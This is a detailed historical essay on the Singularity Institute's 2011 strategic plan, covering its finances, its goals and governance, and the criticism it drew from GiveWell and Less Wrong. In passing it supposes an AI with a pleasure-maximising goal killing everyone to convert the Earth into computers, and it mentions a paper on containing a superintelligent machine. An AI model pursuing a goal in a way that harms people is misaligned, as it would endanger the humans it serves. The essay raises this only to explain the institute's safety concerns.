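# The Singularity Institute's 2011 Strategic Plan: Goals, Priorities and Reception

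## Why did the Singularity Institute write a strategic plan in 2011?

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence was a small American charity that worked on the risks of advanced AI. It was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. On 26 August 2011 it published a short strategic plan that set out its goals in research, outreach and management for the next year or so. The Institute was eleven years old, and this was its first strategic plan.

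Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with two internet entrepreneurs, Brian and Sabine Atkins. In the opening letter of its *Strategic Plan* (2011), the Institute reasoned that once machines are better than people at designing AI, they can improve their own design, and their abilities could then grow very rapidly in an "intelligence explosion". The Institute wanted the resulting AI to have stable goals that benefit people, and called this Friendly AI. In an interview that MIRI (2011) published that September, Luke Muehlhauser, then a newly hired researcher, explained why good intentions would not be enough. An AI with the goal of maximising pleasure might kill everyone by turning most of the Earth's resources into computers that run as many blissful digital minds as possible. He thought most of the open problems were in mathematics and philosophy,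 which was why the Institute had no AI software to show.

The Institute's Singularity Summit, a yearly public conference on emerging technology, had run since 2006 and drew about 1,000 people. Its online forum on rationality, Less Wrong, dated from 2009 and grew out of hundreds of essays by Yudkowsky, who wanted a community able to think clearly about problems like Friendly AI. The Institute gained donors and recruits through the forum. In the summer of 2011 it also ran two residential courses in better reasoning, Rationality Minicamp and Rationality Boot Camp. A separate charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), took over this work in 2012. The Minicamp syllabus ranged from probability theory to body language and "optimal philanthropy", meaning giving where it does the most good, which people soon called effective altruism. Muehlhauser admitted in the interview that the Institute's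 focus on both AI and human rationality confused outsiders.

### Where the money came from

In February 2011 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, interviewed Jasen Murray, who ran the Institute's visiting fellows programme, and a few others. The interviewees put the Institute's costs at about $500,000 a year. It had four full-time employees: Yudkowsky on $80,000, the president Michael Vassar on $60,000, the chief operating officer Amy Willey on about $50,000 and the researcher Anna Salamon on $36,000. The fellows programme, which brought in promising people for a few months at a time, cost another $15,000 a month. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, gave $250,000 of this, between a third and a half of the total.

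Brandon Reinhart, a Less Wrong reader with no ties to the Institute, soon examined the same subject with better documents. For *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), he worked through the Institute's Form 990s, the public financial returns that American charities file each year with the tax authority. He found a handful of large donors where he had expected a broad base of small ones. In 2007, Thiel, Brian Cartmell and Robert Zahra together gave $323,000. The Institute had run a surplus in every year except 2008, and the Summit had begun to bring in more than it cost, but the reserves would not have covered a year of spending.

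Relying on a few rich supporters also raised a legal issue. American tax rules generally require a public charity to get a fair share of its support from the general public. According to one appeal made on its behalf on Less Wrong, the Institute was running short of this public support. Small gifts allowed it to accept more from big donors.

Reinhart also found that the Institute's 2009 tax return reported a loss of $118,803 to theft, nearly a fifth of the $631,794 in gross receipts that Willey reported to GiveWell for that year. Readers of his study wanted to know more. One found it embarrassing that a group devoted to protecting humanity from extinction had failed to protect its own bank account, and suspected that the Institute had kept quiet for that reason. Others replied that the Institute had pressed criminal charges, that board members could now watch the accounts online, and that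 three recent major donors now sat on the board with Vassar and Yudkowsky.

Despite this, Reinhart came away with a favourable view of the Institute and decided to donate. He asked it to itemise its programme spending, tell supporters from time to time what its researchers were working on, and say what it would do with extra money. He also wondered how a donor could ever check the value of the core research, since tax returns could not show it.

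### Pressure to explain itself

In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), a blog post from June of that year, Karnofsky responded to several requests for an opinion on the Institute and did not see a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell took a second look in an interview in February 2011, when Karnofsky asked whether substantially more money would lead to substantially more activity. Murray and his colleagues answered that the Institute had no immediate plans for more funding, though they mentioned some possibilities, including better premises and Vassar's idea of a panel of experts to sort out the research on subjects such as nutrition. They added that a team to build a Friendly AI might one day cost several million dollars a year. It was still an odd answer from a charity that had just finished a fundraising drive, which had brought in $250,000 according to MIRI's *Tallinn-Evans Challenge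 Grant Success!* (2011).

Karnofsky agreed with the Institute that an unfriendly AI could threaten human survival and that a friendly one, if it came first, would do enormous good. But he doubted whether the Institute's people and their work would make any difference. He saw few achievements he would call "impressive", meaning things that many had tried and few had managed, such as patents, publications or commercially viable inventions. He did not think the mission strictly required any of them, but he thought people with rare insight should be able to turn some of it into results that outsiders could recognise. He also thought that trying to do so would hold them to a standard other than their own intuitions.

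The Institute gave two replies. First, it was trying to publish more in academic journals, but releasing general advances in AI might be dangerous because they could help someone build unfriendly AI first. Second, it had changed course a lot. For example, Yudkowsky had stopped designing a programming language, Flare, when he decided it was the wrong problem. Karnofsky was not persuaded by the first reply and thought the second was fair enough, though he would keep waiting for results. Both sides rejected the argument that a tiny chance of saving the world is reason enough to donate. The Institute's case to donors therefore depended on its team and its approach, and it had no document explaining that approach.

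Even Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and one of the Institute's main donors, had the same difficulty. Karnofsky put his doubts to him in a phone call in May, which they later wrote up (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said the staff were very intelligent and immersed in the right problems, but that they seemed to have enough funding for what they were doing and should think about how they would scale up the research if they had more. Dario Amodei, who joined the call and co-founded the AI company Anthropic a decade later, objected instead that the notions of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever actually happened.

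Muehlhauser later called Murray's answers in the February interview problematic and unrepresentative. Louie Helm, by then the Institute's director of development, said that Karnofsky had himself chosen to interview a man who ran a student programme and knew nothing about the organisation's funding needs, and had then published the notes without showing them to anyone in charge. Karnofsky replied that he had written to Vassar, who set up the meeting with Murray, and that both Vassar and Willey had sent corrections. The notes support him on Willey, since the heading credits her and Murray with comments and corrections, and a marginal comment quotes her email about the 2009 receipts. Helm conceded that he had not known the details.

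The milder complaint, that Murray was a poor spokesman, may well be right. But the chief operating officer had read the notes and let "no immediate plans" stand, so it seems more likely that the Institute had no agreed answer in February 2011 than that Karnofsky had asked the wrong person. When Muehlhauser defended the Institute on this point, he said it had since provided an answer, and cited the strategic plan first.

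Less Wrong readers were also asking about the Institute's plans and progress. In June one of them posted *SIAI's Short-Term Research Program*, which quoted a 2007 announcement. The Institute had then intended to apply an existing machine-learning program called MOSES to its own learning method, and to hire two research fellows to study self-modifying AI in practice and in theory. The reader asked what had become of this plan and why there was no timeline or progress report. Commenters replied that, as far as they knew, Ben Goertzel, a former director of research, had run the practical experiments, which lapsed when he left, and the people now in charge thought such work unsafe. A commenter who knew the staff insisted that they were doing a good deal but were bad at keeping track of it, and that Yudkowsky knew little about what his colleagues were doing.

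Muehlhauser said in the same thread that the most exciting developments in years were under way, but that he could not yet talk about them. One reader offered the Institute $500 to say when they would happen, and another $500 if they happened on time. Another reader would have moved some of his giving from VillageReach, a health charity, to the Institute if he had had more information.

### An earlier attempt at public goals

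The Institute had tried to commit itself publicly once before. Its 2010 fundraising drive, the Singularity Research Challenge, let donors pay for individual projects, mostly academic papers. Carl Shulman, who had written several of the Institute's papers as a volunteer and joined the staff in 2011, reported that hardly any donors wanted to fund a particular project. Two papers were funded individually, and the rest of the donations went into general funds.

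Many of the papers were eventually written in some form, but after long delays. One, on how to contain a superintelligent machine, was accepted at a conference that the organisers then cancelled. Two more were meant for a journal's special issue, which never appeared. An outside author agreed to write a paper about philanthropy and AI risk but didn't deliver it, and the person who took over hadn't finished it either. Shulman attributed the overall problem to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long a task will take. The Institute had expected to find skilled people easily, through the fellows programme and elsewhere, who could make progress on such papers. He wrote that the system for keeping donors informed of progress had "failed badly".

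Some of this was bad luck, since nobody at the Institute could have prevented a conference from being cancelled. The failure to report is harder to excuse, because donors who had paid for a list of papers could not easily find out which ones existed. Reinhart and the June poster made a similar complaint a year later.

### Drafting and release

Muehlhauser did the most to produce the plan, though he was new to the Institute. He had been living in Los Angeles and writing popular articles for Less Wrong, and had assumed he was not special enough for the Institute, even as an unpaid fellow. Helm, a former visiting fellow, talked him into applying. Muehlhauser moved to the San Francisco Bay Area as an intern in April 2011, and Helm returned to Berkeley to volunteer soon afterwards. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, Muehlhauser recalled that the plan was one of his first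 projects. He spent more than a hundred hours on it, working with everyone in the organisation, and Helm helped with the writing. The board ratified the result.

In 2012, while answering a long critique by Karnofsky, Muehlhauser discussed why the Institute had not written a strategic plan sooner. He wrote that in his first weeks he had felt uneasy about asking anyone to donate, because he could see the Institute from the inside. He did not accept that lack of money had prevented a plan, since one cost almost nothing and was covered in any beginner's handbook for charities. Yudkowsky's explanation was that he had known he could not run an organisation himself, and that the people he hoped would do it had not managed either. The two accounts are broadly compatible. The complaints of early 2011 made a plan desirable, and Muehlhauser's arrival meant that someone would write it.

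Muehlhauser did not yet lead the Singularity Institute when it published the plan on 26 August 2011. Vassar, who was president from 2009 to 2012 according to the Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, signed the opening letter. The board hired Muehlhauser as a research fellow and Helm as director of development on 1 September, then made Muehlhauser executive director in November. In 2012, Muehlhauser listed the lack of a strategic plan among the Institute's failings before September 2011, although it had published one that August.

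The plan's cover reads "Updated: August 2011", but there is no sign that the Institute ever published an earlier version. Muehlhauser called this the first strategic plan, and the forum announcement, *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), says that "we now have" one. The cover date is probably that of the last internal draft.

MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Strategic Plan 2011* (2011), the notice on the Institute's website, presented the plan as part of a wider effort at transparency. The timing also suited the Institute's fundraising. MIRI's *Announcing the $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge* (2011), published on 22 July, promised that a group of backers, including Helm, would match every donation made by 31 August, up to $125,000. The Institute's stated aims for the coming year included a simpler website with planning and policy documents. Publishing the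 plan partly met that aim five days before the drive ended. One past donor wrote on the forum that the "disappointing" GiveWell interviews had counted against giving again that summer.

MIRI's *2011 Summer Matching Challenge Success!* (2011) announced that the drive had reached its target near midnight on 29 August, two days early and three days after the plan appeared. It is hard to tell how much the plan contributed. Muehlhauser credited perhaps a fifth or a quarter of the money to *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, fan fiction that Yudkowsky was publishing online. Nobody gave more than $25,000, and more than forty people gave $1,000 or more, so the donors were a broader group than the one Reinhart had found in the tax returns. With the September hires, the Institute had eight full-time staff, who cost it $368,000 a year.

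## What did the plan commit the Institute to?

The plan is a few pages long. After Vassar's letter, it gave the Singularity Institute's mission as "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society" and listed four values. Safety meant taking extraordinary precautions with a project that might affect billions of lives, much as engineers build extra safety measures into a bridge. Rationality meant methods from cognitive science, probability theory and decision theory, the study of how to choose well. Empiricism meant testing beliefs against reality. Precision was the belief that the most important problems can only be solved by finding the exactly correct answer among many that look possible.

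Safety and precision are the Institute's most distinctive values. Muehlhauser's example of a pleasure-maximising AI illustrates both, since its goal sounds almost right but the small error is fatal. Empiricism fits the rest of the plan less well. There was no superintelligent machine to test, the Institute's leaders reportedly thought practical experiments with self-modifying AI were unsafe, and none of the plan's goals is an experiment.

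The Institute described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Its three core strategies were to solve research problems, attract people and money, and run itself better. Under these it listed 20 numbered goals, with four for research, nine for outreach and seven for the organisation. Many had sub-goals.

### Research

The Institute wanted to solve open problems in Friendly AI theory and related fields. It planned to clarify the problems, find people able to solve them, and put those people to work. It also planned to estimate the current level of risk from AI.

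Clarifying the problems had to come first because the Institute had no list of them that an outsider could work through. A mathematician can't work on "make AI friendly" without defined terms and some way of recognising an answer. In the forum thread *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011*, one reader recalled that another member had got good answers from MathOverflow, a question-and-answer website for research mathematicians, and that most of the effort had gone into stating the questions formally. The reader thought that a good problem attracts clever people more than cash does, and asked whether the Institute should publish its problems before offering prizes. Muehlhauser agreed, and said that he, Yudkowsky and others were already doing this under the plan's first goal. Another commenter suspected that this would be the hardest part.

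Recruitment depended on the same work, because gifted students can hardly judge whether they have something to contribute until they have seen the problems, and the Institute would have struggled to judge it too. Its recruiting ideas focused mostly on young people with exceptional mathematical or programming ability. Staff would visit universities, get to know professors of relevant subjects, and ask those with large classes to mention the key ideas. They would also attend events such as the Math Olympiad and TopCoder, a programming competition. The Institute hoped to hire more researchers and recruit more research associates, who were outside researchers affiliated with it but not full-time staff.

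To estimate the risk, the Institute planned to assess the prospects for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, and to build detailed models of how an intelligence explosion might happen and what might cause it. This goal comes last of the four, although the case for the others partly depends on it. A donor choosing between the Institute and a health charity would want to know how likely the catastrophe was and how soon it might happen.

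### Outreach

Most of the nine outreach goals extended the Institute's existing work. It would keep running the Singularity Summit, look for corporate sponsors, and hold Summits abroad, perhaps in Australia, if they could pay for themselves. The Institute also intended the Summit to help research, noting that some speakers, including the philosopher David Chalmers and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, had gone on to produce important work relevant to its mission.

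Less Wrong had more than 100,000 visitors a month, and the Institute called it a "resource". It planned to recruit supporters there, keep the forum active with new posts, and write materials to make local meetups more enjoyable and productive. It also wanted members to solve problems together, as they had done in decision theory. Another sub-goal was to encourage critical thinking more widely, because the Institute needed a larger pool of critical thinkers for recruiting, projects and fundraising. Since it also planned to give up its own rationality courses, it was relying on others to do much of the training.

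The Institute also wanted to publish academic work that would spread its message and clarify its arguments. It planned to build relationships with people in optimal philanthropy, humanism and critical thinking, who shared many of its values, and to expand its volunteer programme. It also planned to redesign its website, add introductory material and videos, and place articles on sites such as Singularity Hub. It hoped to reach the general public through the radio programme *All Things Considered*, the technology site Gizmodo and documentary makers.

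The plan put Yudkowsky's books on rationality under the same goal as the media work. According to the notes of Karnofsky's February interview (Open Philanthropy, 2011), there were to be two books. Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into something readable and marketable.

The last outreach goals concerned fundraising. The Institute would apply for grants, especially from funders that supported work on the safety of other future technologies, such as synthetic biology and nanotechnology. Such grants would have made it less dependent on a few rich supporters. It would also keep its donor database current, write to donors more regularly and maintain a public list of those willing to be named. These steps were modest but necessary after the failures Shulman had admitted.

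### Running the organisation

The first organisational goal was to encourage a new body to take over the rationality courses. The plan gives only one reason, that the Institute could then focus on Friendly AI research. MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, December 2011* (2012) attributes a second reason to the plan, the "branding confusion" caused by working on both AI risk and rationality education. The plan does not mention this, though Muehlhauser had made a similar point in his September interview.

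Several other goals show that the Institute's management was still basic. It wanted a better but safe return on its reserves, and lines of credit because paying staff and renting event spaces caused "recurring cash-flow pinches". New staff and visiting fellows would get a proper orientation. Employees would have job descriptions and goals with dates, and would keep work logs that the board and executives could read. The logs would have helped with the poor record-keeping that a commenter on Less Wrong had described. The Institute also promised to advertise its vacancies, which would let it consider people outside its own circle.

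### Charity Navigator's guidelines

The most specific of the 20 goals was to follow the guidelines of Charity Navigator, an American organisation that rates charities for donors. It had rated charities on their finances alone for almost ten years, according to Alliance magazine's *Ratings shake-up as Charity Navigator launches CN2.0* (2011). In July 2010 it introduced measures of accountability and transparency, and in September 2011, just after the Institute published its plan, it began to count them in its ratings. *Charity Navigator 3.0* (Burns, Lara and colleagues, 2012) lists 17 of these measures. Charity Navigator took 12 from a charity's Form 990 and checked the other five on its website.

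The Institute turned part of this list into nine sub-goals. Most of the explanations below follow *Governance and Related Topics*, advice that the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) posted in 2008. The explanation of the privacy policy draws on Workplace Privacy Report's *Not for profits charities might attract more donors with improved website content* (2022), which quotes Charity Navigator's reasoning.

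| What the Institute would do | What it tells a donor |
|---|---|
| Publish its Form 990s and other management documents | Where the money came from and where it went |
| Grow to five independent board members | People without a job, family or business tie to the charity help to oversee it |
| Publish accounts audited by an independent accountant | An outsider has checked the figures |
| Publish a conflict-of-interest policy | The charity has a procedure for cases where a director or employee stands to gain personally |
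| Publish a whistleblower policy | Employees can report suspected financial wrongdoing in confidence |
| Publish a records retention policy | The charity has rules for keeping and destroying the documents that an investigator might need |
| Publish a policy for setting senior officers' pay | The charity has a set process for deciding salaries, ideally one run by people with no stake in them |
| Publish a privacy policy | Whether the charity may sell or share the donor's name and address |
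| List its board members on its website | Who is responsible for the charity |

These nine sub-goals cover ten of the 17 measures, because Charity Navigator counted having an audit and posting it on the website as separate measures. The Institute left out the measures on board minutes, loans to insiders, payments to board members, the chief executive's salary, a list of key staff, and showing the board the Form 990 before filing it. It may already have been meeting some of these. It also left out "material diversion of assets", which means serious theft or misuse of a charity's money. The 2009 theft would presumably have counted as one. No new policy could undo it, but an audit and a whistleblower policy would make a repeat less likely.

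The nine varied in importance and difficulty. *Improving your Rating on Charity Navigator* (2023), a guide by the accounting firm Wegner CPAs, lists the points for a later version of the rating system. A charity started with 70 points and lost 15 for lacking an independent board, up to 15 for lacking an audit, and about four for each missing policy. If the weights were similar in 2011, the board and the audit mattered far more than the rest.

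They were also the hardest to arrange. Someone can draft a privacy policy in a day or two, but an audit costs money and requires orderly books. Forum commenters had described the board that spring as three major donors plus Vassar and Yudkowsky. If they were right, the Institute needed at least two more outsiders.

Meeting Charity Navigator's guidelines would not have earned the Institute a rating. Ken Berger, then Charity Navigator's chief executive, wrote that his organisation evaluated only charities with annual revenues above $1 million, about six per cent of those in the United States. The Institute's revenue was well below that level. Its plan went further than the guidelines in one respect. Charity Navigator only checked Form 990 to see whether a charity had policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowers, records and pay, while the Institute promised to publish all four.

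Berger said in Kiplinger's *How Your Charity Measures Up* that without such policies, even a financially healthy charity carries a higher risk of not spending a gift as the donor wishes. That was a reasonable concern for anyone who had read about the theft, but the measures had little to do with the quality of the charity's work. In a July 2010 statement in eJewishPhilanthropy's *The Changing Landscape of Accountability*, Charity Navigator acknowledged that it could not yet judge whether charities' reports about themselves were true, only whether they reported anything. It was still testing a way to rate how charities report their results when Burns and colleagues studied it in 2012. The Institute could therefore have met every guideline without answering Karnofsky's doubts about its research.

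### Priorities and funding levels

The Institute named four priorities for 2011–2012:

- **Public-facing research on creating a positive singularity**, meaning a good outcome from the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Publishing more would advance the mission directly and make the Institute more credible, which would help it to raise money and work with the best researchers.
- **Outreach, education and fundraising**, especially among the rationality community, which had been a critical source of money and talent. Yudkowsky's books might reach the technical researchers the Institute needed, and the wider effort could diversify its funding.
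- **Organisational effectiveness**, through the good practices of other charities.
- **The Singularity Summit**, which spread the message, raised funds and sometimes brought in new researchers.

These priorities cover nearly everything the Institute did except the rationality courses, which it meant to hand over. Within research, they favour work that outsiders could read, and this was the closest the plan came to the recognisable results Karnofsky had asked for. They do not include solving the problems of Friendly AI theory, which was the central aim of the research strategy.

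The plan ends by listing what the Institute would do at two funding levels, which answered GiveWell's question about how it would use more money. If fundraising stayed steady, the Summit could keep growing, since it needed no extra funds. The Institute would redesign its website and invite four to eight more research associates who worked on AI, decision theory and related subjects. It would open its improved volunteer site to the public and find more people to organise the volunteers. Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, would finish his books for a general audience before returning his full attention to Friendly AI, the Institute's central problem. The list for this funding level includes no new full-time researchers.

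The second level assumed that fundraising would rise by $500,000 and stay there. That was about as much as the Institute already spent in a year. It would then do everything on the first list and add the following:

- two more full-time researchers;
- a two-week summer programme for young people who had qualified for the American training programmes for the mathematics or computing Olympiads, or had done comparably well elsewhere, for example by finishing in the top 50 in the Putnam, a mathematics competition for undergraduates;
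- large cash prizes for solving important problems;
- places for tenured professors to do research at the Institute during a sabbatical;
- workshops or seminars, perhaps with the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford.

The summer students would learn about decision theory and anthropics, which studies how to reason from the fact that one exists as an observer. They would then try research of their own. The Institute hoped they would produce useful results and that one might become a colleague.

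This was much better than "no immediate plans", but the Institute did not say how much any of the items would cost. At the salaries it paid Salamon and Yudkowsky in February, two researchers would cost between $72,000 and $160,000 a year before taxes and benefits, leaving at least $340,000 for everything else. A donor could not tell how much of that would go to prizes or workshops, or which items would come first if the Institute raised only $200,000.

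### How good was it as a plan?

None of the 20 goals has a deadline, although the Institute was asking its employees to work towards dated goals. The priorities cover 2011–2012, but the Institute did not state which goals it expected to reach in that time. In *Revisiting SI's 2011 strategic plan*, Muehlhauser (2012) recalled hoping that the Institute could achieve most of them by the end of 2012, though he knew that the list was longer than its resources allowed. He had never expected to solve problems in Friendly AI theory by then, and he had always meant the grant applications for later. Readers in 2011 could not have known this, because the plan listed these long-range goals alongside the website redesign.

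The goals have no budgets either, and apart from Yudkowsky's books, hardly any of the work is assigned to a named person. A donor who wanted to know why the risk estimates were late, for instance, would not have known whom to ask.

Measures of success are almost as scarce. The clearest are the five board members, the four to eight associates and the publication of certain policies. These all concern the organisation or its size, and there is no equivalent for the research, such as a number of papers or a description of what would count as clarifying a problem. Research is harder to schedule than a whistleblower policy, and the Institute had reason to be careful after the late and missing papers of its 2010 drive. But it could have promised a list of open problems by a certain month, because Muehlhauser was already working on one.

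The Institute also gave little argument for its choice of strategies. MIRI (2013) later described its earlier work as research, rationality training and the Summit. The plan proposed to give up the training and keep the Summit, without comparing what each had contributed. Even a reader who accepted the mission might have wondered whether the Summit was worth the staff time, or how many researchers it had brought in. The Institute wrote only that it "sometimes" brought them in. It could at least have printed the Summit's income and costs, which Reinhart had already found in its tax returns.

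## How did Less Wrong readers respond?

Michael Anissimov announced the plan on Less Wrong in the post *Singularity Institute Strategic Plan 2011* and asked readers to email their comments. The post also received about twenty replies, most of them grateful. The first commenter thanked the Institute for giving people something to discuss, then raised several objections.

### The August thread

The main objection came from a commenter who asked why the Institute was keeping the Singularity Summit if it was handing over rationality training to concentrate on Friendly AI. The plan did not explain this. A slightly suspicious reader might conclude that some people inside the Institute opposed the training but nobody there opposed the Summit.

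Other readers took this as a proposal to get rid of the Summit, and defended the split. One wrote that donors expected their money to go towards AI, which included the Summit, and that most people would never do anything connected with AI research however well they reasoned. The same reader argued that the link also hurt rationality training, since many atheists and sceptics considered the singularity a fringe belief. The user jimrandomh was more concerned that, in the best case, rationality courses could pay for themselves in every major city, which would be wonderful but might take up all the Institute's attention. Muehlhauser replied that the Institute might hand over the Summit one day, but that handing over the training was more urgent. His colleagues generally agreed and were still working out how to do it.

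The commenter answered that they had never wanted the Institute to drop the Summit. They wanted it to reword the plan so that the question would not occur to a reader. This was a fair request. The plan omits Jimrandomh's reason, which was perhaps the best anyone gave.

After learning that Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky were already writing up the Institute's open problems, the same commenter asked whether Yudkowsky had changed his mind about doing research in the open. According to the reply, Yudkowsky had never thought that all of it had to be secret, much of the work on Friendliness was safe to do in public, and a forthcoming document called "FAI Open Problems" would outline that work. Because the Institute thought some advances were too dangerous to release, writing the document also meant deciding which problems were safe to publish.

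The Institute also hoped that forum members would help to solve the problems. A reader called Normal Anomaly looked forward to seeing the list of problems "you" intended to work on, and another member asked whether she meant "we". She did not think she was competent to work on problems like those in decision theory. When the other member encouraged her to improve, she answered that she was working towards neuroscience. She was only one interested reader, but the Institute could not assume that the forum's enthusiasm would turn into research.

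Another commenter wanted the Institute to engage publicly with its strongest critics, naming Karnofsky, the mathematical physicist John Baez, the economist Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who wrote about the future of AI. All four could follow the arguments and still disagreed with the Institute, so it would gain a great deal by convincing them or showing that they were wrong. The commenter admitted not following some of the mathematics, and judged the importance of Karnofsky's objections partly by how many votes his latest post had received. Someone answering for the Institute said in the forum thread that it had an internal list of papers to write, which would deal with many public objections, and that it did not want to be sidetracked by replying to every critic. That is reasonable as a general policy, but Karnofsky was worth answering because he advised donors for a living, and Muehlhauser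 did write him a long reply the following July.

The past donor whom the GiveWell interviews had disappointed sent another $500 after reading the plan, on top of $500 given in the January drive. This was the clearest sign that the plan had changed anyone's mind, though the sum was a tiny fraction of the summer drive's target and nobody else in the thread reported a gift. The donor cited the steps on transparency, efficiency and outreach to other organisations, and the fact that the Institute was responding to criticism, but did not mention the research goals. A second reader said that many people had been wary of donating without a clearer idea of what the Institute would do with the money.

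### Signs of a revision

The Institute probably corrected the plan after reading these comments. One reader reported a missing word on the fifth page, where the Institute promised to "build more relationships the optimal philanthropy" and other communities. The PDF that the Institute left on its website includes the missing "with". Another reader, listing favourite goals, numbered "Estimate current AI risk levels" 1.5, but it is 1.4 in that PDF.

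The first commenter had complained that the third and fourth research goals "bleed into each other". The third goal in the current PDF is to use "researchers and research associates" to solve open problems, which looks like a merger of two goals, one for each group. A merger would account for the change in numbering, and would explain the word "Updated" on the cover at least as well as an internal draft does. This is inference from what readers quoted, and emails from supporters could have prompted the same changes. If the Institute did revise the plan, it did not address the first commenter's main objection.

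### Would professors take the Institute seriously?

Muehlhauser invited questions on Less Wrong in November 2011, hours after he became executive director. The user quartz asked how he would deal with the "perceived and actual lack of rigor" in the Institute's work. Quartz wrote that almost no academics believed the Institute did high-quality research, which was likely to hinder a plan that relied on professors to find researchers. Yudkowsky had recently said at the Summit that building Friendly AI mostly required a rigorous understanding of artificial general intelligence. If so, specialists in AI and machine learning should have been able to recognise good work by the Institute, but they did not. Quartz thought the Institute's publications were mostly high-level arguments.

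James Miller, an academic who taught game theory, defended the Institute. When another user asked which research he had seen in enough detail to call high-quality, Miller replied that he was writing a book on the singularity and had read most of Yudkowsky's work, some of which he used in his classes. He also admired Shulman's papers, including one on AI arms races and one written with the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what human evolution implies for the difficulty of building AI.

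Shulman also cited David Chalmers, who had called the Institute's decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the Institute had not done more to tell academic philosophers about it. He said that Bostrom, Omohundro and Miller had found the Institute helpful for their own work, and that Evan Williams, a philosopher at Purdue, had discussed Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* in his dissertation at greater length than his other two inspirations, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls. Shulman conceded that these people were a minority and that nobody on the Institute's staff had a doctorate.

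This shows that some serious academics valued the Institute, but it hardly answers quartz's question, which was about researchers in AI and machine learning. Most of the people Shulman named were philosophers, and only Omohundro clearly worked in either field. Omohundro, Chalmers and Miller had also all spoken at the Summit, so they were not a random sample of their professions. A computer science professor who had never heard of the Institute would still have had little reason to send it a gifted student.

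Shulman also explained why there was so little technical work to show. Yudkowsky had done most of it, with some help from Marcello Herreshoff, but had spent several years writing online and working on his book, partly to recruit a larger team. Yudkowsky was also reluctant to release anything that might help people build artificial general intelligence.

Muehlhauser gave his own answer in a video. He first took quartz to be asking about academic journals, and said that this had once been his greatest concern. In March 2011 he had argued on Less Wrong that journal papers would make the Institute more credible and help other researchers contribute. He changed his mind after moving to the Bay Area in April. He now thought that more people read Yudkowsky's posts and Bostrom's online drafts than read the journals, and that most of the work on a journal article came after the important ideas were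 written down. Publication also took between four months and two years, and reviewers disliked ideas that sounded strange.

As an alternative, he described the Polymath Project, in which the Cambridge mathematician Tim Gowers posted an unsolved problem on his blog in 2009 and invited anyone to help. Within 37 days, 27 people had written about 800 comments, and Gowers was confident that they had solved the problem. Muehlhauser said the Institute had already done something similar, though more slowly, when Yudkowsky posted open problems in decision theory and forum members proposed solutions.

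The comparison with Gowers works for decision theory but not for most of the Institute's research. Gowers began with a mathematical problem that his readers could recognise and work on, while the Institute was still trying to write its problems down. When asked what a mathematician as good as Terence Tao could do for the Institute, Muehlhauser listed several questions, such as how an AI able to rewrite its own code should make decisions. He said the Institute wanted to explain these in full technical detail, work he had been "quite excited" about in August, but was short of researchers and money.

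When Muehlhauser asked quartz to clarify, quartz said the goal was a textbook on the mathematics of Friendly AI within fifteen years, comparable in quality to the standard works on causality and computation, and that journals were not the point. Muehlhauser said he would love to see such a textbook too, as long as it did not teach people how to build dangerous AI, and agreed that research would have to increase. He estimated that the Institute had 30 to 40 papers "just waiting to be written", with the thinking already complete. This was not very reassuring for a reader who doubted the rigour of the work, since gaps in an argument often appear only when someone writes it out in full.

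In another exchange, Muehlhauser listed recent research progress, including work on decision theory and on how an AI could learn human values. He joked that the progress on self-modifying AI was finding many solutions that probably wouldn't work. He said the Institute had put more effort into building a movement than into advanced research, because three researchers could achieve more by enabling twenty others to join them. A reader suggested stating this priority in the mission statement and asked when the Institute would switch to research. Muehlhauser said he didn't know precisely and that it partly depended on funding.

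This was a clearer account of the Institute's priorities than anything in the plan, where research comes first among the three strategies. It also helps explain the complaint about rigour, since readers were judging the Institute as a research group when, according to its director, it was mainly recruiting for one.

### Had the recruiting worked?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who had published an attack on the secure-connection protocol SSH2, asked about the results of that recruiting. Yudkowsky had put years into Less Wrong and Overcoming Bias, the blog he had written for earlier, but this had apparently not produced a single full-time Friendly AI researcher for the Institute. Wei Dai asked whether the Institute had expected this, and whether it was at the start of a snowball effect or had already got most of what it could from the forum.

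Shulman said that growing numbers of talented people in mathematics and computer science were showing interest, and that some had started doctorates in AI, but there had not been much of a team or research programme for them to join. He said that Yudkowsky would return to AI full-time after his book, and that the Institute would take on more people then. Shulman was fairly confident that, with plenty of money, the Institute could assemble a competent team from people he already knew. He was less sure that it could attract a large share of the world's best talent, and noted that the Manhattan Project had employed 21 past or future Nobel laureates.

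The Institute's best researcher had stopped doing research to attract other researchers, but those he attracted had no team to join because he was busy. Even the higher of the plan's two funding levels would have added only two full-time researchers.

### Should the Institute publish its reasoning?

Wei Dai also worried about what would happen if the recruiting succeeded. A well-funded team might build a dangerous AI by accident during an experiment, or make a philosophical or programming error in one that it believed to be friendly. It could also leak discoveries to others or start an arms race. He feared that the Institute would go ahead without properly weighing these dangers, and asked it to publish the reasons for every major strategic decision and the measures it used to judge its projects. It could do this, for example, by releasing the minutes of its board meetings.

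Shulman thought the worry was reasonable. He would rely less on the team's talent than on its motives, culture and willingness to work out the theory before writing code. He thought a good team would abandon a design it could not show to be safe.

Wei Dai replied that a team might prove a design safe and still be wrong, because of an error in the proof or in its definition of "safe". This often happened in cryptography, even after decades of work on how to prove systems secure. Another commenter objected that proofs about ordinary algorithms fail less often. Wei Dai suggested that this was because people can test an algorithm and can easily define what it means for one to be correct. Neither was true of Friendly AI. The risk of a mistaken proof is the strongest part of his case for openness. If even a careful, well-meaning team can be confidently wrong about its own proof, outsiders need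 to be able to check its reasoning.

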